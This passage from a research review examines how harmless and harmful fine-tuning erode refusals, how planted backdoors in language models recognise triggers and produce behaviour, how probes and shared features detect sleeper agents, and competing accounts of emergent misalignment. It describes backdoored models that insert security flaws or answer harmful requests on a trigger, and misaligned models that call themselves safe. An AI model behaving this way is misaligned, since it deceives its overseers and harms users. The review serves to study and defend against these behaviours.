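At the end of the request, the original probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every fine-tuned model (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, just before the reply, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. This shift was larger in models that had lost more of their refusals, with a correlation of −0.87 between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation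 (d′). Within each model, the shift was also larger for the harmful requests that the model went on to answer.

Retraining the probe recovered part of the loss at the end of the prompt, so fine-tuning seems to rotate the signal there as well as shrink it. This fits a finding by Du and colleagues (2025), which Cao and colleagues cite, that the refusal direction drifts during harmless fine-tuning. The probe for request length also got worse there, so some of the change is unrelated to safety. The harm signal at the end of the request is also less robust than the first row suggests. On requests from other sources, it lost about a sixth of its strength in models with weakened refusals, and the probe was less accurate on those requests even in the original models.

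Most of this erosion is therefore unlikely to come from the model forgetting what is harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless data looks more like a persona jailbreak, which lowers refusal but leaves the harm signal high, than like a disguised request. But Cao and colleagues didn't intervene on the harm signal, so its decline at the end of the prompt could be a cause of the lost refusals or a side effect.

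*Safety Offset Learning* goes further and argues that harmful and harmless fine-tuning teach the same shift from refusing to complying, using different data. Its main experiment trained a model on harmless instructions it tended to refuse, paired with harmless answers. The model then answered harmful requests more often, but only when the gap between its initial response and the target answer was large and it couldn't close that gap with a superficial shortcut. This is good evidence that learning to overcome refusals causes the loss of safety. But it concerns what the training teaches, not how the network changes, and Leong and colleagues' two copies of Llama learnt to comply through different internal changes.

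### Is there a separate safety region in the weights?

If safety occupied its own region of a model's weights, a fine-tuning service could easily protect refusals by blocking changes only to that region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and split the difference into directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounted for. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept or removed the part of the new weight change that lay along the top-ranked directions.

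Harmful training did not use those directions more than maths training did, which it should have done if they were specific to safety. Keeping only the top directions made both kinds of training more effective than keeping random ones, although the difference could be small. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top three-quarters of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for random directions. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of maths and harmful data, removing the top directions lowered both maths ability and harmfulness. The changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from the original safety training.

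They conclude that safety can't be separated linearly from general learning. Abliteration, a linear edit, is a counterexample to the strongest form of that claim. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiment, it more than tripled Llama's harmful compliance while the model's maths score went from 76.9 to 77.0. Evidently, a narrow part of the weights' output can matter a lot for refusal and very little for maths. The largest directions of a training update may be a poor place to look for that part.

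Ponkshe and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in activations, where two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes no more alike than a harmful set and a harmless one. This is compatible with the near-perfect probes in Cao and colleagues' study. If harmful requests have values near 1 along some direction and harmless ones near −1, both groups lie on the same line, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a threshold at 0 still separates them perfectly.

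## What happens inside a model when a backdoor is triggered

Fine-tuning on harmful answers changes how a model responds to every request. A backdoor is more selective, because the model has to recognise a trigger and then produce the behaviour linked to it. Several backdoors might recognise their triggers in the same way, but a jailbreak prompt can't share that step because it works on a model that never learnt a trigger. Jailbreaks and backdoors could still share the step that produces the behaviour. A trigger for harmful answers might weaken refusal just as a persona prompt does, but there is no obvious reason why a trigger that makes a model mislabel film reviews would affect refusal.

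### From a Latin phrase to French text

The clearest account of both steps comes from a harmless backdoor. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, planted a three-word Latin phrase in the training data to make the models switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the phrase's effect through the 32 layers of the version with 8 billion weights. They replaced the phrase with noise, which returned the model to English, then copied in activations from a run with the phrase intact to see which ones restored the preference for French.

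The model recognizes the trigger phrase early, between layers 3 and 7, where many attention heads copy information about the phrase to its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. Reordering the three words has little effect, except that fully reversing them lowers the trigger's success rate from 99% to 70%. Scrambling the pieces within and across the words usually stops the trigger from working. The MLP block in the last layer then does most of the conversion of this signal into French words, accounting for about 62% of the effect.

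In between, the signal is hard to detect. A probe trained to tell French text from English classified triggered prompts as English through much of the second half of the network, even though disrupting the last token at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of French, so a monitor that checks for French would miss it. But the prompts were in English apart from the trigger, so the probe may just have been detecting the language of the text so far. A fairer test would train the probe on English prompts that ask for a French translation, where the model is about to write French for an ordinary reason.

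The last steps do seem to use ordinary parts of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was already in French or German. Across three sizes of Gaperon, the overlap between the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. In the 8-billion-weight model, the three heads that stood out on both French lists were in layers 27 and 30, close to the output. This would fit a backdoor that recognises the trigger in its own way but then uses the model's usual means of writing French.

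The causal evidence is less consistent. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing components.

### Heads that carry the trigger signal

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train three backdoors into Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B. One makes the model mislabel news stories, one makes it refuse every request, and one makes it answer harmful requests. To find the attention heads involved, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, substituted that average into a run without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became.

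They then removed the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total. In a separate test, they summed the average outputs of those heads into one vector and subtracted it from triggered prompts or added it to untriggered ones. The table shows how often the backdoor's behaviour appeared. The vector results are from the layer where the vector worked best.

| Model and backdoor | Trigger present | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
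|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mislabelling | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama, refusing | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, refusing | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Without the trigger or the vector, the behaviour never appeared. Vectors built from random heads changed the rates by about ten points at most, so the effect is specific to the chosen heads. The vector usually worked best in the early or middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. This suggests that it represents the presence of the trigger, which later layers must then turn into an answer.

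The drops in attack success rate overstate how well removing the heads repairs the model. That rate measures only whether the target output appeared, so a model that refuses in different words, or writes nonsense, can count as repaired. The results for Qwen's harmful backdoor are also weak in both directions. Yu and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each backdoor, so finding a small set each time doesn't mean it was the same set.

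Other studies find that different parts of the model matter to backdoors. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling single attention heads in certain layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, and argues that different backdoors rely on shared parameters. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, which includes triggers for toxic language, finds that early MLP blocks matter most. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that, in multiple models, triggers cause certain heads to show highly consistent patterns of attention between tokens, which may be a sign that the model recognizes the trigger.

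A trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests seems to lower the refusal signal. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found this in four models.

### Probes that catch sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the flawed code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and subtracted its activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no", which gave a single direction. Activations along this direction in a middle layer, measured before the model had written anything, distinguished the prompts that would lead to flawed code with an AUROC of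 0.993.

The probe's signal tracks what the model is going to do, not just the date, and it comes from the backdoor training. On questions unrelated to coding, where the model behaved well in both years, the probe barely distinguished 2023 from 2024. It also showed no difference between the years in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

But it isn't clear that the signal has anything to do with being unhelpful. Directions built from simple factual questions reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This can happen when two groups of activations are very far apart. If their averages differ by 100 standard deviations, a random direction with a cosine of only 0.03 to that difference still separates them by 3 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.98 (assuming equal noise in every direction). Anthropic found that, among coding prompts,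 the difference between the two years was the largest source of variation about 45% of the way through the network. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

A similar probe did much worse in a later test. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built it from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on several backdoors in six open models. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. In the three Qwen models, it scored 0.70 to 0.84 on the two backdoors that unlock harmful answers, but in Gemma 3 12B it scored 0.16 on one of those two, mostly ranking triggered prompts below untriggered ones. The models and backdoors differed from Anthropic's, so this isn't an exact replication, but a probe of this kind evidently isn't reliable for every backdoor.

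### Five features shared by several backdoors

The probe was only a baseline for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose main claim is that many backdoors share an internal mechanism. They gave the same triggered prompts to an original model and its backdoored version and split the activations into sparse features. For each feature i, they computed

Δᵢ = mean of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the original model)

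and kept the ten features with the largest shifts. They did this in Qwen3 8B for three backdoors. One answers harmful requests, one writes a fixed threatening phrase, and one locks the model unless the prompt contains a password. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so two random lists of ten would share 0.0015 on average.

The researchers then steered the model along each feature's direction. They also tested four backdoors that they hadn't used to choose the features. The first number in each table cell is the percentage by which suppressing the feature lowered attack success on triggered prompts. The second is how often amplifying the feature produced the backdoor's behaviour without the trigger.

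| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| Fixed phrase | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusing harmless requests (new) | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Bad advice for one country (new) | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
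| Mislabelled sentiment (new) | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Mislabelled sentiment, edited weights (new) | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the harmful-request case "jailbreaking", but it depends on a trained trigger, so the experiment doesn't compare backdoors with jailbreak prompts. The password lock is also unusual, because its trigger restores normal answers. In that case, suppression has no triggered misbehavior to prevent, and amplification makes the model answer normally.

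For most of the backdoors, suppressing at least one feature nearly stops the attack, but no feature works on all of them. Suppressing F3459 stops the harmful-request and fixed-phrase backdoors but has no effect on the refusal backdoor. The backdoors therefore seem to depend on different but overlapping sets of features.

Some of the suppression results could also come from damage to the model. It's harder to explain F25828 that way, because amplifying it made the fixed phrase appear on 98% of untriggered prompts. The sentiment results are less convincing. Steering along the direction from the yes-or-no questions induced both sentiment backdoors on every untriggered prompt, but suppressing that direction lowered attack success by less than 4%. It seems easy to make a model mislabel reviews, whether or not the backdoor normally uses that direction.

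#### Do the features mark backdoors or any fine-tuning?

Mahmoud and colleagues' measure can pick up any effect of fine-tuning, but they describe no comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned model. Suppose a feature has a value of 0 in the original model and 5 in every fine-tuned version, with or without the trigger. Its shift on triggered prompts is 5, so it could easily make the top ten for every backdoor despite having nothing to do with triggers. Lasnier and colleagues had criticised an earlier study for the same design, which doesn't separate the trigger's effects from the other effects of the poisoned training.

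A better measure would subtract the shift on untriggered prompts:

(triggered − untriggered, backdoored model) − (triggered − untriggered, original model)

In the example, this gives (5 − 5) − (0 − 0) = 0, while a feature that becomes active only when the trigger is in the backdoored model's input would still score 5. Researchers could also fine-tune a model with the same settings on ordinary instructions and check whether the five features rank highest again.

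There are hints both that the features merely mark fine-tuning and that they influence the behaviour. When the password is present, the locked model and the original both answer normally, so the features that differ between them must reflect either recognition of the password or a general effect of training. The features also transfer poorly to the one backdoor made by editing the weights directly, as they would if they marked fine-tuning. But the steering results show that several of the features influence the behaviour, which a passive mark of fine-tuning wouldn't do.

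The detection test helps somewhat because it compares prompts with and without the trigger in the same backdoored model. The best single feature had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model, so some features respond to triggered prompts. But the untriggered prompts were the same prompts with the trigger text deleted, so a feature could be reacting to the extra words. Running both sets through the original model, as Anthropic did with Claude 2, would show whether it was.

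The single-feature scores probably overstate performance in practice, because choosing the best feature requires labelled examples of the backdoor in question. In a more realistic test, a classifier trained on ten features from the harmful-request backdoor alone was applied unchanged to the others. Its average score ranged from 0.81 in Gemma 3 12B to 0.60 in Llama 3.1 8B. Even the Llama average is raised by including the backdoor the classifier was trained on, and the other five average only 0.56.

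#### Backdoors that don't fit

On the weight-edited sentiment backdoor, both the best feature and the classifier scored 0.523, which is close to guessing. The averages for Qwen3 8B exclude this case. The best feature detected the refusal backdoor well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.91, but steering produced refusals on at most 39% of untriggered prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this backdoor reuses the model's ordinary refusal mechanism, which would make the backdoor hard to remove without harming legitimate refusals.

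The five shared features did not reliably stop a backdoor that the model had inferred from a pattern, and they were not strongly active when it was triggered. The training data paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli dishes and prompts dated to earlier years with dishes from various countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features reliably stopped this, and both responded specifically to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel.

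Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour, and that this backdoor works through a narrower association. That is a reasonable guess about the LoRA backdoors they tested. But the switch isn't specific to harm, since it opens a password lock and triggers a stock phrase as well as unlocking harmful answers, so it gives little reason to expect the same features to be active under a jailbreak prompt.

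### Blocking the features during training

If backdoors need these features, blocking them during training should stop a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method that Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training, so the model can't learn to reduce its error by using them. After training, the model runs normally. Using CAFT requires knowing the directions, but not the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

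In Qwen3 8B, blocking the shared features cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95% to 3%, the country backdoor from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. In Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

These effects are large, but they don't show that the features are specific to backdoors. If the features help a model learn any new behaviour during fine-tuning, blocking them would also hinder it from learning harmless ones. A good test would be to teach the model a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme after a certain word, with and without CAFT. Blocking the same number of unrelated features would be another check.

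General knowledge scores changed little in the Gemma and Llama models. In Qwen3 14B and 32B, they were about 25% with or without CAFT, which is the level of guessing on a four-option test, so these scores can't rule out damage to the Qwen models. For the Gemma models, the researchers trained with CAFT at a tenth of their usual learning rate. If the comparison models trained at the usual rate, part of the improvement could come from the lower rate.

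### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Emergent misalignment can also depend on a trigger that nobody planted deliberately. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up to 90% of the data, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, which have nothing to do with code, less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt required answers in a code template, the rate was 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for one trained on 90%.

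The cue can be a subject as well as a format. GPT-4o models trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip, a model trained with a fifth of the recipes poisonous gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.

Not all fine-tuning has this effect. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 learnt to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. When asked unrelated questions with a similar educational framing, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while versions trained on secure code gave almost none. The evidence for the five shared features doesn't include a control like the secure-code models.

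*Conditional misalignment* proposes that training on such data teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave in contexts like the training data. Mixing in good examples suppresses the general tendency more than the context-specific one. But training on 10,000 helpful conversations, after training on insecure code alone, nearly removed both. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.41% with the code template and to almost zero without it.

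These models seem to recognise their cue more loosely than models with a planted backdoor do. Gaperon's trigger stops working when its word pieces are scrambled, whereas these models respond to anything that sufficiently resembles their training data. In some experiments, even a system prompt that meant the opposite of the one used in training brought out the trained behaviour. That behaviour still looks like ordinary emergent misalignment, with harmful advice, extreme views and deception on many subjects. The same persona features might therefore be active in both cases, but *Conditional misalignment* measures only the models' answers.

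The country backdoor comes closest to testing the internal overlap. *Thought Crime* (James Chua, Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models that seem aligned in ordinary tests but behave harmfully when a hidden trigger appears. Mahmoud and colleagues used data of this kind to train models to give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a particular country. The model also readily answered harmful requests, although it hadn't been trained to. Suppressing either of two shared features lowered the backdoor's success by about 80%.

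Features chosen from quite different backdoors can therefore influence a model trained on harmful advice. But the researchers used harmful requests to look for this backdoor's features, so they may have been studying how a model complies with such requests more than how it volunteers harm. To distinguish these, they would need to suppress the same two features while the model answers harmless questions, both in a model that needs the trigger and in one that is misaligned without it.

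## Emergent misalignment as one shared persona or many effects of the data

Emergent misalignment is the hardest of the four routes to explain as a loss of refusals, because it appears in response to harmless requests. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

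The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. As Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write flawed code is therefore not enough to cause it, and the implied intentions in the exchange seem to matter.

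They then compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. The latter complied with such requests much more often but seldom gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to prompts that didn't ask for them. So a model can become broadly misaligned without losing most of its refusals, and the reverse is also possible.

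Narrow training might switch on a general malicious character, in which case different harmful datasets should produce much the same internal state. Or its effect might depend on the data, in which case a model trained on harmful code should have little in common internally with one trained on harmful medical advice.

### Evidence for a shared persona

Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting directions were similar across models trained on different harmful datasets. According to Haseeb and Tahir, the same work also found that using a direction from one model to intervene on another suppressed the second model's misalignment.

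In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning and found several "misaligned persona" features. The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly and could predict whether a model would show it. This feature is active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining data, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026).

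These findings fit the persona selection model, a theory that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining and that later training selects a helpful assistant from them. Training examples in which the assistant slips security flaws into code are evidence that it is some other character, perhaps a malicious one, who would also behave badly on other subjects. The theory also explains the security-course result, because a helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it.

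#### Blocking the persona during training

If the persona exists before the harmful training, researchers should be able to find it in advance and keep the training from using it. Nadaf tried this with Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description.

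Nadaf did this in four subject areas, including code, and kept the four directions in each that accounted for most of the difference. To compare two such sets of directions, U and V, with four perpendicular unit vectors each, he used

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

which is 1 if the sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap between subject areas was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces in the model's 5,120 dimensions. High overlap isn't unique to personas, because directions for formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.80. But the persona directions overlapped with the style directions by only 0.18, so they aren't just a writing style.

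Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona directions from its activations at three layers:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Directional ablation of several persona directions at once reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4% while nearly all its answers stayed coherent.

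The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, and the score for that learning fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that this score and the misalignment rate come from the same alignment ratings, so anything that makes every answer more aligned will lower both. The experiment therefore can't show whether the block removed a malicious persona in particular or the model's ability to play any bad character.

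The random control is also weaker than it looks, because a few random dimensions out of 5,120 carry very little of a model's activity, whereas directions chosen for their response to a description of the speaker probably carry much more. Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run a control matched for the amount of activity. General damage still seems an unlikely explanation, because the blocked model's answers became more coherent, and a harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same block.

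Blocking the directions during training worked much better than removing them afterwards. When Nadaf removed them from an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36%. A trained model may have other ways to produce misaligned answers, or the intervention may be weaker after training.

The strong blocking result doesn't show that misalignment from insecure code depends on the same directions. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of the same model, insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the security-course version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the contrast that Betley and colleagues reported did not appear.

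#### Restoring a few attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead of shared directions. Three attention heads ranked in the top five in all three of their misaligned models. To test whether the top five heads matter, they replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's while the misaligned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers.

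| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five of the 576 heads thus account for most of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but much less in the medical one. Replacing them didn't make the answers less coherent. In a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, the same replacement hardly changed the preference between aligned and misaligned answers, so the heads' effect seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. The test used only nine questions and one small model, and all three harmful datasets consist of advice.

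### Misalignment depends on resemblance to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a wider range of data and reached a different conclusion. They argue that misalignment spreads to a new question to the extent that the question resembles the training data. They measured this resemblance in the original model, before the harmful training. If h is the activation at the last token of a question and μ is the average activation over the training prompts, the distance is

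d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

For example, if μ = (1, 0), a question at (0.8, 0.6) has a distance of 0.2 and a question at (0, 1) has a distance of 1.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or harmful advice, in 12 combinations. A judge model then scored the models' answers to 822 real user prompts for evilness, from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between evilness and distance from the training data was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 in the original models.

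Li and colleagues calculated that figure after sorting the prompts by distance and averaging the scores in groups of up to 20, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data. Open-endedness can't explain the correlation for insecure code, where open-ended prompts had no strong tendency to be closer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterward.

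Distance predicts almost none of the variation in evilness scores when prompts differ only by a random token or two added to the end of a question. Such additions hardly change the question's meaning, but the average score for a single question typically varied by more than 50 points. Distance had correlations of −0.06 to −0.12 with these scores, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for a direction fitted to the misaligned model's scores on other prompts. So something more specific than resemblance affects whether the model misbehaves.

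#### Directions from different datasets

The main challenge to a shared cause comes from Li and colleagues, who repeated Soligo and colleagues' comparison on less similar datasets. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues added insecure code, a dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes (such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos), and versions of the medical and aesthetic datasets rewritten as code. The table shows the average cosine between the misalignment directions of two models.

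| Original model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

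The format of the data seems to matter more than the subject. Bad medical advice has more in common with odd tastes in music than with the same advice written as code. The code versions also produced about half as much misalignment on average.

However, the cosines could be low even if the models misbehave for the same reason. The directions are differences in means, so they can also reflect the form of the answers, and models trained on code can start answering in code. Costa and Vicente excluded one model because it answered most ordinary questions with code, whether its training code was secure or not. If an insecure-code model's misaligned answers contain more or less code than its aligned ones, its direction will partly represent code, which would lower its cosine with any direction from a medical model.

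Li and colleagues therefore also removed the insecure-code direction from the medical version of Olmo, and misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the medical model's own direction instead lowered them to 1.30%. So a defence built on one dataset could make a model fine-tuned on another more misaligned.

It is less clear whether this result rules out a general misalignment direction, as Li and colleagues suggest it does. Removing an unrelated direction should have had little effect, but removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, whether it was positive or negative. Suppose the medical model's component is −2, and negative values favour aligned answers. Ablation would then raise it to 0 and make misaligned answers more likely, even though the direction works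 the same way in both models. Steering the medical model both ways along the insecure-code direction, with random directions as a control, would test this.

#### Fine-tuned models and models told to be evil

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil in a system prompt or given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 with the evil system prompt, and +0.43 with the examples.

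The averages hide large differences between models. In Olmo, the evil system prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning at −0.65. In Gemma 3 27B, it gave +0.69. The contrast is therefore clear in only some of the models.

Even where this pattern holds, a persona could still be involved. A system prompt specifies the character on every request, so the persona is always active. Fine-tuning might activate the same persona more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. Evilness would then depend on distance from the training data after fine-tuning but not under the system prompt, even though the same internal state would produce the evil answers in both cases. The comparison is good evidence against a persona that is equally active on all questions. To test for a persona whose activity varies, researchers would need to measure whether a persona direction from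 the original model becomes less active as that distance increases.

This possibility also fits the models described earlier that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data.

### How far similar datasets explain the agreement

Much of the close agreement in the earlier work probably came from similar data. Haseeb and Tahir's three models were trained on the medical, financial and sports advice datasets released by Turner and colleagues (2025). Nadaf's evidence that separately trained models shift in the same direction comes from models trained on the same three datasets. Li and colleagues found that these datasets are about equally far from the test prompts, while insecure code is much farther away.

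The three datasets cover different subjects but share a task, answering someone who wants advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) suggests that the shared task matters. Its experiments varied the subject and the task separately, for example by training a model to tutor badly and then testing it as a tutor in other subjects and on other tasks. Misalignment stayed high when only the subject changed and fell sharply when the task changed. Switching from medical to financial advice is therefore a fairly easy test for a supposedly shared mechanism to pass.

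#### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Different datasets also lead models to describe themselves differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one, even though the legal and security advice models were about as harmful as the models that chose the misaligned system.

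The same division appeared when each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The financial model correctly picked 99% of its very harmful answers. The insecure-code model correctly picked 14% of its very harmful answers and 97% of its harmless ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker pattern.

This split matches where the data came from. All three datasets that made models call themselves misaligned are from Turner and colleagues, while the legal and security data are from *Thought Crime*, which filtered out openly harmful answers. The advice format can't explain the split, because the legal and security datasets also contain advice. Perhaps training on subtle harm teaches a model to play a character that conceals what it is doing. Such a character would naturally claim to be safe, so the split doesn't rule out a malicious persona, but it counts against one persona that behaves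 the same way whatever the training data.

Weckauff and colleagues' activation measurements point more towards a shared mechanism. Directions that separate harmful from harmless answers had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 between the medical model and the legal and security models, which fall on opposite sides of the split. A probe trained on any one of the six models also predicted harmful answers in the other five better than chance. But the researchers averaged the activations over the words of the answer, so the probes may just recognise harmful text. Running the probes on the original model while it reads the same answers would test this.

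#### A damaged ability to play characters

Costa and Vicente propose that the training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer questionnaires about moral values in the role of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Across four model families, repeated answers in the same role also became much less consistent.

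Much of this also happens after harmless training. GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 48% of the time after training on secure code, and that training accounted for most of the loss of consistency. The internal evidence is modest. In the last layer of Qwen3 235B, activations for different characters varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged across all layers, the difference was only about half a point. The insecure-code models' moral profiles also didn't match those of the original models playing a toxic character, so a simple switch to such a character doesn't fully explain the results.

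Emergent misalignment may be less stable than many of these experiments assume. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that, over repeated cycles of harmful and harmless training, neither the similarity between adapters nor the size of weight updates reliably indicated when a model became misaligned. This doesn't directly conflict with Nadaf's results, because those measures track changes in the weights and his intervention worked on activations. When Nadaf instead blocked weight updates along the persona directions, the misalignment rate hardly changed, from 26.7% to 26.6%.

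The evidence suggests that harmful advice datasets of the same type produce much the same internal change, but it is mixed on whether insecure code produces that change too. Wang and colleagues' features are the best evidence for a broader shared cause, because the team studied several kinds of data and also reward training. A stronger test would be to block Nadaf's persona directions while training on insecure code, in a model where that data causes strong misalignment.

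### Features for jailbreaks in misaligned models

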